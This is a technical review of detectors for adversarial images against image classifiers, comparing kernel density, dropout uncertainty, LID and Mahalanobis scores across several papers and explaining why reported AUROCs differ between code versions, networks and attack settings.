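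### Kernel density and dropout uncertainty

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, start from the idea that natural images fill only a thin region, the data manifold, of the space of all possible images, and that each class has its own part of that region. An adversarial perturbation changes the model's answer without turning the image into a real member of the new class, so it should push the image off the manifold.

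Their first measurement tests how well an image fits in with the class that the model assigns to it. They take the activations φ(x) of the network's last hidden layer and compare them with the activations of every training image xᵢ in the predicted class:

K(x) = Σᵢ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

A low K(x) means that few training images of the predicted class lie nearby, which is suspicious. The bandwidth σ sets what counts as nearby. A training image at distance σ adds 0.37 to the sum, and one at distance 3σ adds about 0.0001. If σ is too small, the density is a set of isolated spikes around the training images, and if it is too large, the density is almost flat. The right value depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between networks.

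Density works well when the adversarial image lies far from the training images of its new class. It works less well when the image has landed close to them. For those cases, Feinman and colleagues use the network's uncertainty. They leave dropout switched on, so that random parts of the network are missing on each pass, and classify the same image T = 50 times. With ŷₜ as the vector of class probabilities on pass t, the uncertainty is

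U(x) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ‖² − ‖ (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ ‖²

U(x) is zero if all 50 passes agree exactly, and it grows as they diverge. Images near a decision boundary should have a high U(x), because removing a few neurons is enough to change the prediction. The method is called Bayesian uncertainty because earlier work showed that a network trained with dropout approximates a Bayesian model. Both measurements can miss an image that is near the new class but far from any boundary.

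The full detector is a logistic regression on density and uncertainty. It learns a weight for each from labelled examples, and the weighted sum is the detector's score.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Kernel density can fail to distinguish an adversarial point from a normal one. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two artificial points, one normal and one adversarial, that each have 50 neighbours and a kernel density of 0.92. The neighbours are arranged differently around each point, and LID measures this difference.

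In a space of m dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the m-th power of its radius. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 4 in two dimensions and by 8 in three, so anyone who knows two radii and two volumes can recover the dimension as m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁). LID replaces volume with the share of the data within distance r of the image. If F(r) is that share, the LID at distance r is r·F′(r)/F(r), and the LID of the image is the limit as r shrinks to zero. In practice there are only finitely many neighbours, so Ma and colleagues use an estimate from the distances r₁ to r_k of the k nearest ones:

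LID(x) = − [ (1/k) Σᵢ ln( rᵢ / r_k ) ]⁻¹

If k = 4 and an image's neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of their ratios to the largest distance are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their mean is −0.592, and the LID is 1.7. If the neighbours lie at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the mean is −0.118 and the LID is 8.5. The second image has almost all its neighbours near the edge of the ball, as expected in a space of many dimensions. Multiplying every distance by the same factor changes neither result, so LID needs no bandwidth.

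Ma and colleagues expect adversarial images to have high LID because a perturbation can use every direction of the image space, while real images vary in far fewer directions. The neighbours of an adversarial image are also likely to come from more than one class, and together they span more dimensions than any single class.

The detector finds an image's k nearest neighbours in a random minibatch of 100 normal images, because searching the whole training set would be slow. It uses k = 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10. An estimate from so small a sample is noisy, and a minibatch of 1,000 gave better detection. The detector repeats the estimate at every layer of the network, from the input to the softmax, which gives 26 numbers per image for the CIFAR-10 model. A logistic regression then learns one weight for each number. On CIFAR-10, only the layers from the first fully connected one onwards can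 separate Carlini-Wagner images from the rest on their own, and the softmax separates them best.

In the main comparison, Ma and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression for each attack, so every attack tested had been seen in training. They chose k, and σ for the kernel-density detector, by average AUROC over all five attacks.

### Noisy negatives and discarded images

Both papers include equal numbers of clean and noisy images in the non-adversarial class. Networks usually still classify an image correctly after a little random noise is added, so a detector that rejects noisy images would discard usable inputs without improving security.

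Feinman and colleagues match the noise to the attack. For FGSM and BIM, they add Gaussian noise with the same average L2 size as the adversarial perturbation. For attacks that push pixels to their extreme values, they flip as many randomly chosen pixels as the attack changed. The negative class therefore changes with the attack, and raising ε changes it too. In Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the perturbations have a mean L2 size of 2.74 for FGSM and 0.37 for Carlini-Wagner, so the noisy images in the Carlini-Wagner test are close to clean.

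Noisy negatives make detection harder for some attacks but not others. With FGSM on MNIST, Feinman and colleagues found that 92.2% of adversarial images had a higher dropout uncertainty than their clean originals, but only 79.5% had a higher one than their noisy copies. With the version of BIM that stops at the first misclassification, the two figures were nearly the same, at 99.2% and 99.5%. Zhao and colleagues mention only benign images as negatives, but if the rivals' original code added its usual noisy images in the 2021 re-run, the rivals were tested on somewhat different negatives from the new detector.

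Both papers also discard every image that the target model misclassified before the attack, since an attacker gains nothing by perturbing it. This is sensible for the positives, but it probably makes the task easier for the negatives, because clean images that the model classifies correctly should have higher densities and lower uncertainties than those it misclassifies. A deployed detector would also receive misclassified images, which made up 15% of the CIFAR-10 test set for Ma and colleagues' model and 17% for Feinman and colleagues' model.

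Neither paper mentions removing failed attacks. On MNIST, Ma and colleagues' target model still classified 10.43% of the early-stopping BIM images correctly. If those images had stayed in the test set and scored like clean ones, no detector could have exceeded an AUROC of about 95%, but LID reached 99.60%. Either Ma and colleagues removed the failures without reporting it, or LID responds to the perturbation even when the attack fails.

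### The shared code and its versions

The code base started with *detecting adversarial samples*, the repository Feinman and colleagues published with their paper. It contains Keras scripts that train a target model, attack it and test the combined detector. The public version of Ma and colleagues' code, *lid adversarial subspace detection* (2018), takes kernel density and dropout uncertainty from Feinman's repository and adds LID and the Carlini-Wagner attack. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) used the models and default detector settings from Ma's repository. For the 2021 re-run, Zhao and colleagues took their target models from Feinman's repository and LID from Ma's.

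Anyone who follows this chain from the outside would call the results re-runs of the same code. The versions differ in several places, though:

- For FGSM and BIM on MNIST, ε is 0.30 in the first repository and 0.40 in the second.
- The first repository stops with an error message if the user asks for the Carlini-Wagner attack, because its authors had not added it.
- The preset bandwidth for MNIST is 1.20 in the first repository, while Ma and colleagues report 3.79. Both use 0.26 for CIFAR-10.
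- In September 2018, Ma added batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, to the target models. A user who trained a model after that date had a different network from the one in the paper.

The published scores do not always match the published settings. For FGSM on MNIST, Feinman and colleagues report a mean L2 perturbation size of 6.22, and Ma and colleagues report 6.26. The second repository sets ε to 0.40 instead of 0.30, which should have made the perturbations about a third larger, so both papers probably used 0.30. If so, a user who runs that repository unchanged will launch a stronger attack than the paper did. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues report a mean size of 3.39 for BIM with a fixed number of steps. With the listed ε of 0.05 and 3,072 pixel values, the size cannot exceed 0.05 × √3072 = 2.77. Either they used a larger ε in that experiment or the figure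 is a misprint.

Both repositories also include instructions for users to train the target model themselves. The 12-layer network for CIFAR-10 had a test accuracy of 82.6% for Feinman and colleagues, 84.56% for Ma and colleagues and 80.3% for Zhao and colleagues. But the preset bandwidths are right only for the original models, and the code in the first repository prints a warning about this when the detector runs.

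### Kernel density: the original scores and the later ones

The scores that Feinman and colleagues published for each attack are for the detector that combines density and uncertainty. Ma and colleagues report scores for density alone as well as for the combination.

| Dataset and attack | Feinman and colleagues, combined | Ma and colleagues, density alone | Ma and colleagues, combined | Zhao and colleagues, "kernel density" |
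|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 90.57% | 78.12% | 82.43% | 82.67% |
| MNIST, BIM, stops at misclassification | 97.23% | 98.14% | 99.20% | 97.86% |
| MNIST, BIM, fixed number of steps | 82.06% | 98.61% | 98.81% | not used |
| MNIST, JSMA | 98.13% | 68.77% | 90.12% | 98.55% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 97.94% | 95.15% | 95.35% | 97.94% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 72.23% | 64.92% | 70.40% | 70.15% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM, stops at misclassification | 81.05% | 68.38% | 81.33% | 82.55% |
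| CIFAR-10, BIM, fixed number of steps | 95.41% | 98.70% | 98.90% | not used |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 91.52% | 85.77% | 88.91% | 84.21% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 92.17% | 91.35% | 93.77% | 92.17% |

The two Carlini-Wagner scores in the 2021 table that Zhao and colleagues probably took from earlier work match the figures of Feinman and colleagues to the last digit, which indicates their source. The first repository lacks this attack, which would explain why nobody measured the scores again. But Feinman and colleagues used the L0 form of the attack, which changes a few pixels by a lot. On CIFAR-10, its perturbations have a mean L2 size of 2.70, about seven times that of the L2 form that Ma and colleagues used. In those two rows, the 2021 table therefore compares a new detector's score on one set of images with an old score for a different attack.

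The other 2021 scores look like new measurements, but they are probably for the combined detector rather than density alone. The script in the first repository trains the combined detector by default. For early-stopping BIM on CIFAR-10, the 2021 score of 82.55% is close to both combined scores and 14 points above the score for density alone. For JSMA on MNIST, the 2021 score is 30 points above the score for density alone.

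The combined detector's CIFAR-10 scores differ by at most 3.5 points between Feinman and colleagues and Ma and colleagues. On MNIST, Ma and colleagues' scores are 8 points lower for FGSM and JSMA and almost 17 points higher for BIM with fixed steps. The bandwidth changed on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, which fits this pattern. However, the MNIST network and the training of the logistic regression also changed. Feinman and colleagues describe fitting theirs to examples from all four attacks, while Ma and colleagues fitted one per attack. The uncertainty measurement rose for over 90% of Feinman and colleagues' FGSM images on MNIST, but when Ma and colleagues used it alone as a detector, it scored 32.37% against FGSM, which is worse than guessing. They note that it missed most of these attacks but give no reason.

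### LID against Carlini-Wagner: three measurements

| | Ma and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on MNIST, κ = 0 | 99.24% | 89.19% | 95.02% |
| AUROC on CIFAR-10, κ = 0 | 98.94% | 99.05% | 97.99% |
| Attack code | Carlini and Wagner's | Carlini and Wagner's | accounts differ |
| Goal of the attack | targeted by default | untargeted | not stated |
| MNIST model, test accuracy | 99.29% | not stated | 99.1% |

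Random selection of test images cannot explain a ten-point gap on MNIST, because even with only 200 images in each class, the standard error of an AUROC near 89% would be about 1.7 points. Different attack code doesn't explain the widest gap either, since Ma and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both used Carlini and Wagner's own code. The source of the attack code in the 2021 re-run is less certain. Zhao and colleagues at first credited their attack code to the rivals' repositories, but their journal version names Foolbox for this attack.

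One possible explanation for the difference on MNIST is that Ma's repository defaults to a targeted attack, while Lu and colleagues used an untargeted one. An untargeted attack can choose the nearest class, so it usually needs a smaller perturbation. Ma and colleagues report a mean L2 size of 4.21 for their Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST, while Zhao and colleagues, in a separate experiment at κ = 0, measured 1.71 on 100 MNIST images. On CIFAR-10, where the AUROCs agree, the sizes are also close, at 0.37 and 0.41. This is suggestive, but Lu and colleagues give no sizes, and the 1.71 may not come from the same images as the 95.02%.

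The target model is another possible cause. Lu and colleagues used the network from Ma's repository, but two training runs of the same architecture can produce different activations, and LID depends on distances between activations at every layer. The detector's training data may also differ. Ma and colleagues had 80% of all correctly classified test images to fit the logistic regression, about 7,900 for MNIST, whereas Lu and colleagues attacked 1,000 images in total. Random minibatches and random noise also add some variation. None of the three papers changes one of these conditions while holding the others fixed, so the cause of the MNIST gap has not been established.

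### Where BIM stops

The two versions of BIM come much closer to a controlled experiment. In both repositories, one routine runs 50 iterations and keeps the image from each. The first version, which the papers call BIM-a, uses the image from the iteration where the model first misclassifies it. The second, BIM-b, uses the image from the last iteration. The framework, the target model and the attack code are identical, and on MNIST the perturbation limit seems to be as well. These are the scores of Ma and colleagues:

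| Dataset and measurement | Stops at misclassification | Fixed number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dropout uncertainty | 91.55% | 25.46% |
| MNIST, kernel density | 98.14% | 98.61% |
| MNIST, LID | 99.60% | 99.83% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout uncertainty | 81.60% | 97.32% |
| CIFAR-10, kernel density | 68.38% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-10, LID | 82.51% | 99.78% |

On MNIST, changing only the stopping rule turns dropout uncertainty from a good detector into one that performs well below chance, while the other two measurements barely change. On CIFAR-10, all three improve with more steps, kernel density by 30 points, although the doubt about ε makes that comparison less controlled. The CIFAR-10 ranking also changes, with dropout uncertainty 13 points ahead of kernel density when the attack stops early and one point behind when it continues.

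Dropout uncertainty is high near the decision boundary, but after 50 steps of BIM-b an image can lie so deep in the wrong class that dropping half the neurons no longer changes the prediction. On CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues found that only 4% of BIM-b images had higher uncertainty than their clean originals, compared with at least 74.7% for every other attack.

This also explains the lowest score in any of these papers. To test unseen attacks on CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues trained each detector on FGM (their name for FGSM) and tested it on the others. Dropout uncertainty scored 2.65% against BIM-b. Training on FGM had taught the detector that high uncertainty means an attack, but BIM-b images have lower uncertainty than ordinary ones, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A logistic regression with a single input can only keep the order of that input or reverse it. Reversing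 the order turns 2.65% into 97.35%, close to the 97.32% the detector scored when trained on BIM-b itself. Dropout uncertainty therefore separates BIM-b images from ordinary ones almost perfectly when the detector has the right sign.

The 25.46% on MNIST is more surprising, because that detector had trained on BIM-b and should have learned the right sign. The noisy negatives may be the cause. In the data of Feinman and colleagues, 60.7% of BIM-b images on MNIST had higher uncertainty than their clean originals, but only 35.6% had higher uncertainty than their noisy copies. The clean and noisy halves of the negative class push the weight in opposite directions, and a few images with extreme values could determine its sign.

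LID performed better on unseen attacks. When trained only on FGM, it scored 91.61% on BIM-b and 93.32% on Carlini-Wagner, compared with 99.78% and 98.94% when trained on the same attack it was tested on. Much of its lead over the other measurements in the main comparison therefore depends on training on the same attack. On Carlini-Wagner, its margin over kernel density shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.1 with FGM-only training.

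The stopping rule also matters for the 2021 comparison. Zhao and colleagues used BIM-a, which leaves images just across the decision boundary. Their detector counts the steps needed to cross back, so it should do best on such images. BIM-b would probably have been harder for it, although kernel density and LID detect BIM-b far more easily than BIM-a on CIFAR-10.

### The confidence sweep

For the Carlini-Wagner attack, κ plays a similar role to the number of steps in BIM. Lu and colleagues raised it from 0 to 40 on both datasets. At each value, they trained a new LID detector on examples from the same attack and κ, which gives the detector more information than a defender would normally have. They then trained one detector on examples from all five values.

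Lu and colleagues ran the same tests with the elastic-net attack, which is the Carlini-Wagner attack with an added penalty on the L1 size of the perturbation (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels). They set the weight of that penalty to 0.1. The elastic-net columns below are for detectors trained on the same κ.

| κ | CIFAR-10, CW, same κ | CIFAR-10, CW, mixed κ | CIFAR-10, elastic-net | MNIST, CW, same κ | MNIST, CW, mixed κ | MNIST, elastic-net |
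|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.05% | 84.18% | 82.22% | 89.19% | 82.75% | 87.85% |
| 10 | 93.87% | 83.18% | 92.31% | 85.99% | 82.30% | 84.48% |
| 20 | 83.24% | 82.24% | 87.11% | 78.61% | 76.19% | 78.98% |
| 30 | 82.87% | 82.00% | 82.90% | 77.75% | 75.10% | 78.23% |
| 40 | 82.87% | 82.09% | 82.86% | 81.94% | 77.62% | 81.97% |

On CIFAR-10, the AUROC falls from 99.05% at κ = 0 to 82.87% at κ = 40. In the equal-variance normal model, the separation between the two groups of scores shrinks from 3.3 standard deviations to 1.3. The share of attacks that the detector catches at its operating threshold drops from 89% to 40%. Almost all of the decline occurs by κ = 20. On MNIST, the AUROC starts lower, falls 11 points by κ = 30, then rises slightly.

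Lu and colleagues offer no mechanism. One possible explanation is that a confident adversarial image lies among real members of its new class and so has ordinary neighbours. LID's almost perfect detection of BIM-b counts against this, because BIM-b also pushes images deep into the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, however, BIM-b makes much larger perturbations than the Carlini-Wagner attack, and LID may respond to the size of the perturbation as much as to the position of the image.

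Training on mixed confidences gave the detector five times as many adversarial examples, but it did worse on Carlini-Wagner at every κ on both datasets, and lost 15 points at κ = 0 on CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues call this surprising. A likely reason is that the logistic regression has only one weight per layer. If low-confidence and high-confidence images stand out at different layers, no single set of weights suits both, and four fifths of the training examples had a κ of 10 or more. A more flexible classifier on the same LID values might do better, but Lu and colleagues did not try one.

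The elastic-net attack finds many successful perturbations, and the AUROC can differ considerably with the rule for choosing which one to return. On CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, the AUROC is 82.22% when the attack returns the perturbation with the smallest combined size, as in the table, and 93.85% when it returns the one with the smallest L1 size. At κ = 10 the order reverses, with 92.31% for the combined rule and 87.15% for the L1 rule. A real effect of the rule would probably not change direction like this, so some of these differences may be accidents of a particular training run. Lu and colleagues report one score per setting and no measure of spread.

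Lu and colleagues also made adversarial images on a different network and passed them to the target model. On MNIST at κ = 40, elastic-net images made this way fooled the target model about 98% of the time, and the detector flagged only 31% of them. On CIFAR-10 at κ = 40, the detector flagged 18% of the Carlini-Wagner images. That low rate is not much of a fault, because the target model classified 84% of those images correctly, so most of the attacks had failed.

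### What LID was for

Athalye and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that high-confidence adversarial examples can get past the LID detector, and Lu and colleagues tested whether training on such examples would fix this. Ma and colleagues had tried their own attack, which lowered an image's LID while searching for a misclassification. The attack failed on 100% of MNIST images and 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images when the detector read a single layer, and they concluded that an attacker gains little by targeting LID. Raising κ was more effective than this attack.

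Ma and colleagues described LID's main purpose as characterising the regions where adversarial examples lie, and presented the detector as a baseline rather than a finished defence. They say that they ran the attacks with default parameters, did not search for the strongest ones, and left variations in attack confidence to future work. Their 98.94% on CIFAR-10 is for κ = 0, and other researchers reproduced it to within a point at that setting. The figure became misleading only when later papers treated it as LID's score against the Carlini-Wagner attack in general.

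## The Mahalanobis comparison: older detectors moved to PyTorch and larger networks

In its original paper, LID had an AUROC of 98.94% against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. Later that year, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, moved LID from Keras to PyTorch and from a 12-layer network to two much larger ones, where it scored 80.05% and 82.23%. Their own new detector, based on the Mahalanobis distance, scored 87.31% and 95.84% on the same networks. LID may be the weaker detector, or the move may have lowered its scores.

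### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee and colleagues treat the clean images inside a network as a set of Gaussian clouds, one for each class. At layer ℓ they average each feature map down to one number, which gives a vector f(x) for every image x. From the training images they compute a mean vector μ_c for each class c and a single covariance matrix S that all classes share:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − μ_c(i)) (f(xᵢ) − μ_c(i))ᵀ

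Here c(i) is the class of training image i, and N is the number of training images. The confidence score of a new image at that layer is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean, with a minus sign:

M_ℓ(x) = max over c of − (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Suppose a layer has two features, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9, and a class has its mean at (0, 0). Images at (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both 1.41 from the mean in ordinary distance. The squared Mahalanobis distance is (1 + 1 − 1.8) / 0.19 = 1.05 for the image at (1, 1) and (1 + 1 + 1.8) / 0.19 = 20 for the image at (1, −1). The two features almost always rise and fall together in the training images, so an image where they move in opposite directions is suspicious even if it is close to the mean in ordinary distance.

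Two refinements complete the detector. Before scoring, it shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the confidence score:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ M_ℓ(x))

The pixel shift is an FGSM step that uses the gradient of the detector's own score, and its ε is a parameter of the detector, not of the attack. Lee and colleagues found that it helps separate ordinary inputs from abnormal ones. A logistic regression then learns a weight α_ℓ for each layer, and the final score is the weighted sum of the M_ℓ(x̂). Lee and colleagues measured the effect of each refinement only on a different task, telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 93.92% with neither refinement, 98.30% with the pixel shift, 98.37% with the layer weights and 99.14% with both.

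The argument for the Gaussian model is that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, so a network trained with a softmax output might have learned roughly Gaussian features. But many other distributions are also compatible with a softmax output, so the features need not be Gaussian. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested a version of the detector without class means on the same four attacks and found it about as effective. They suspect that detection relies mostly on the directions in which training features hardly vary.

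If they are right, details of the code could matter a lot. The inverse S⁻¹ gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest variances, where a small error in the estimate has the largest effect. *Igeood* (2022) notes that S often has no inverse, so programmers use a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions with zero variance. Two programmers who use different cutoffs for treating a variance as zero could get different scores from the same network.

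### What Lee and colleagues moved, and what they replaced

Lee and colleagues used a 100-layer DenseNet and a 34-layer ResNet as target models, and trained each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (the house numbers). They took the core of the two rival detectors, LID and kernel density, from the library of Ma and colleagues, but the networks, feature extraction, attacks and tuning were new. Their own repository, *deep Mahalanobis detector*, computes LID and Mahalanobis scores in one script.

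The kernel-density detector changed the most. It originally combined kernel density with dropout uncertainty, but the new networks have no dropout, so Lee and colleagues replaced that half with the largest softmax probability. They call the result "KD+PU", for predictive uncertainty, but still cite the original kernel-density paper for it.

The table gives their AUROCs in per cent. In cells with two figures, the first is for a detector trained on that column's attack and the second is for one trained only on FGSM.

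| Target model | Detector | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | KD+PU | 85.96 | 96.80 / 3.10 | 68.05 / 68.34 | 58.72 / 53.21 |
| | LID | 98.20 | 99.74 / 94.55 | 85.14 / 70.86 | 80.05 / 71.50 |
| | Mahalanobis | 99.94 | 99.78 / 99.51 | 83.41 / 83.42 | 87.31 / 87.95 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | KD+PU | 90.13 | 89.69 / 66.86 | 68.29 / 65.30 | 57.51 / 58.08 |
| | LID | 99.35 | 98.17 / 68.62 | 70.17 / 69.68 | 73.37 / 72.36 |
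| | Mahalanobis | 99.86 | 99.17 / 98.27 | 77.57 / 75.63 | 87.05 / 86.20 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | KD+PU | 86.95 | 82.06 / 83.28 | 89.51 / 84.38 | 85.68 / 82.94 |
| | LID | 99.35 | 94.87 / 92.21 | 91.79 / 80.14 | 94.70 / 85.09 |
| | Mahalanobis | 99.85 | 99.28 / 99.12 | 95.10 / 93.47 | 97.03 / 96.95 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | KD+PU | 81.21 | 82.28 / 16.16 | 81.07 / 76.80 | 55.93 / 56.30 |
| | LID | 99.69 | 96.28 / 95.38 | 88.51 / 71.86 | 82.23 / 77.53 |
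| | Mahalanobis | 99.94 | 99.57 / 98.91 | 91.57 / 78.06 | 95.84 / 93.90 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | KD+PU | 89.90 | 83.67 / 68.85 | 80.22 / 57.78 | 77.37 / 73.72 |
| | LID | 98.73 | 96.89 / 55.82 | 71.95 / 63.15 | 78.67 / 75.03 |
| | Mahalanobis | 99.77 | 96.90 / 96.38 | 85.26 / 81.95 | 91.77 / 90.96 |
| ResNet, SVHN | KD+PU | 82.67 | 66.19 / 43.21 | 89.71 / 84.30 | 76.57 / 67.85 |
| | LID | 97.86 | 90.74 / 84.88 | 92.40 / 67.28 | 88.24 / 76.58 |
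| | Mahalanobis | 99.62 | 97.15 / 95.39 | 95.73 / 72.20 | 92.15 / 86.73 |

The Mahalanobis detector beats LID in 23 of the 24 comparisons on seen attacks and in all 18 on unseen ones. Its performance also depends less on which attack it was trained on. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, it detects Carlini-Wagner images slightly better after training on FGSM than after training on Carlini-Wagner images.

The 3.10% AUROC for KD+PU on BIM is the same kind of reversal that dropout uncertainty showed in Keras. Reversing the ranking of the detector's scores gives 96.90%, almost the same as the 96.80% that KD+PU reached after training on BIM.

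In their introduction, Lee and colleagues write that their detector improves on LID on the ResNet by raising the share of Carlini-Wagner images rejected from 82.9% to 95.8% when 95% of clean images pass. In the results section, they give nearly the same figures, 82.2% and 95.8%, as AUROCs, and the table confirms this. The difference matters in practice because, under the equal-variance normal model, an AUROC of 95.8% corresponds to rejecting about 79% of the attacks when 95% of clean images pass, and 82.2% to about 37%.

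### Why did LID lose 17 points?

For LID against Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10, almost every setting changed:

| | Ma and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 98.94% | 80.05% (DenseNet), 82.23% (ResNet) |
| Framework | Keras | PyTorch |
| Target model, test accuracy | 12-layer network, 84.56% | DenseNet, 95.19%; ResNet, 93.67% |
| Layers that LID reads | all 26 outputs, from input to softmax | the ends of the main blocks, 4 or 5 outputs |
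| Attack code | Carlini and Wagner's | a Facebook library |
| Goal of the attack | targeted by default | untargeted |
| Mean perturbation | L2 of 0.37 | L∞ of 0.05 (DenseNet), 0.08 (ResNet) |
| Neighbours k, from a minibatch of 100 | 20 | best of nine values from 10 to 90 |
| Data for the logistic regression | 80% of correctly classified test images | 10% of test images |

Sampling error does not explain the difference, because with about 9,000 images in each class the standard error would be only 0.3 points. A general fault in the port is also unlikely, because it would probably have lowered LID's scores. Against FGSM, LID scored 98.20% and 99.69% in PyTorch, well above the 78.91% that Zhao and colleagues measured when they re-ran it in Keras.

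The attack may be the main cause. The Carlini-Wagner objective printed by Lee and colleagues rewards a higher classification loss without limit, whereas the original stops doing so once the wrong class leads by κ. Code that followed the printed formula could push images well past the decision boundary, as a high κ does. Lu and colleagues found that LID's AUROC on CIFAR-10 drops to about 83% for κ of 20 or more, close to the scores here.

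The KD+PU results also point to the attack. With κ at zero, the attack can stop when two classes are tied, and the largest softmax probability is then at most about one half. Networks with 94% or 95% accuracy usually give clean images a largest probability near 1, so this probability alone should detect such images almost perfectly. Yet KD+PU, which includes it, scored only 58.72% and 55.93%. Either the attacked images were not near a tie, or the detector had a fault. A histogram of their softmax probabilities would show which.

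Lee and colleagues do not give the pixel scale of their perturbations, which makes the sizes harder to compare. FGSM's mean L∞ size of 0.21 on the DenseNet would be very visible if pixels ran from 0 to 1. If they standardised the pixels first, as is common in PyTorch, 0.21 would equal about 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale, the same as in Keras.

### ENAD: the same scores again, until the attack is unseen

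In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021) reused the two architectures, three datasets and four attacks to test ENAD, an ensemble of LID, the Mahalanobis detector and a one-class support vector machine (SVM). The SVM learns a boundary around the training images' activations and flags inputs whose activations fall outside it. A logistic regression combines the scores of all three detectors at all layers.

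For seen attacks, Craighero and colleagues' LID and Mahalanobis scores are within one point of those of Lee and colleagues in 47 of 48 cases. The exception, LID on DeepFool with the CIFAR-100 ResNet, differs by 2.1 points. Such close agreement suggests that Craighero and colleagues used the trained networks available for download from Lee and colleagues' repository. It also makes an error in the 2018 table unlikely, but it does not explain why LID scored so much higher in Keras, because the later study kept most of the conditions that differed from the Keras experiments.

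For unseen attacks the agreement is worse. Eleven of the 36 scores differ by more than 2.1 points, three of them by a wide margin:

| Detector, target model, attack | Trained on that attack: Lee / Craighero | Trained on FGSM: Lee / Craighero |
|---|---|---|
| LID, DenseNet on CIFAR-100, BIM | 98.17% / 98.11% | 68.62% / 31.45% |
| LID, ResNet on CIFAR-100, BIM | 96.89% / 96.76% | 55.82% / 46.06% |
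| Mahalanobis, ResNet on CIFAR-10, CW | 95.84% / 95.90% | 93.90% / 84.75% |

In both LID rows, Craighero and colleagues selected k = 90 whether they tuned on FGSM or on BIM, so the drop from 98% to 31% must come from the weights of the logistic regression. They also computed an AUROC for each layer to see which layers detect each attack best. On the DenseNet, FGSM is easiest to detect in the middle layers and BIM in the last one, while the best layer for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner depends on the dataset. On the ResNet, the last layer is best for DeepFool, and the second or fourth is mostly best for the other attacks. Weights that suit FGSM can therefore do no better than chance on BIM, or worse than chance if LID moves in the opposite direction there.

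This may also explain why the two studies disagree. Almost any sensible set of weights gives LID an AUROC of about 99% against FGSM, so the training data hardly constrain the weights. Small differences in how the data are split could then produce different weights, which would barely change the AUROC against FGSM but could change it a lot against BIM. A single AUROC for an unseen attack is a weak basis for ranking detectors unless the researchers repeat the training and report the spread.

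### One detector, three ways of training the target model

Lee and colleagues changed the target model along with everything else. Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, come closer to changing only the target model. They trained the same 110-layer ResNet architecture on CIFAR-10 in different ways and ran the Mahalanobis detector on each version.

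A residual network passes an image through a series of blocks, each of which adds a correction r_m(x_m) to the activations x_m. The new regulariser penalises the total size of the corrections:

C = Σ over images Σ over blocks ‖r_m(x_m)‖²

Karkar and colleagues then train the network to classify the images correctly while moving their activations as little as possible. They prove, under some assumptions, that this makes the network smoother on ordinary images but not necessarily elsewhere. Ordinary images should then follow similar paths through the network, and adversarial ones should be easier to distinguish. They also train a version with reverse cross-entropy, an older method that encourages the network to give equal probabilities to the classes it does not predict.

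Against Carlini-Wagner, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC is 88.33% on the normally trained network and 94.31% on the regularised one. A second set of measurements, from an experiment on images from other datasets, includes the reverse cross-entropy network and gives standard deviations over five runs:

| Training of the target model | Test accuracy | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Karkar and colleagues' own detector, AUROC |
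|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.52% | 88.38% ± 2.94 | 99.32% ± 0.14 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 93.1% | 88.28% ± 2.22 | 96.53% ± 0.58 |
| With the new regulariser | 93.52% | 95.22% ± 0.90 | 99.31% ± 0.07 |

Higher test accuracy alone does not explain the gain in AUROC, since reverse cross-entropy brought more than half of the accuracy improvement but none of the AUROC improvement. Adding the regulariser also cuts the lead of Karkar and colleagues' own detector, which tracks the size and direction of the corrections from block to block, over the Mahalanobis detector from about 11 points to 4.

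Karkar and colleagues, however, generated new adversarial images for each network, with 10 iterations of Carlini-Wagner, and kept the failed attacks in the test set. A change in the failure rate alone could therefore have changed the AUROC. But they also report detection rates for successful attacks only, which rise from 83.5% to 93.9%, while the false-positive rate falls from 12.4% to 7.4%. So the Mahalanobis detector does work better on the regularised network. If the five runs share one trained network per method, though, the standard deviations don't include the variation between training runs.

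These scores are also not directly comparable with the 95.84% that Lee and colleagues report for their ResNet. Karkar and colleagues replaced the logistic regression with a random forest, which worked better for all the detectors, and trained it on 90% of the test images instead of 10%.

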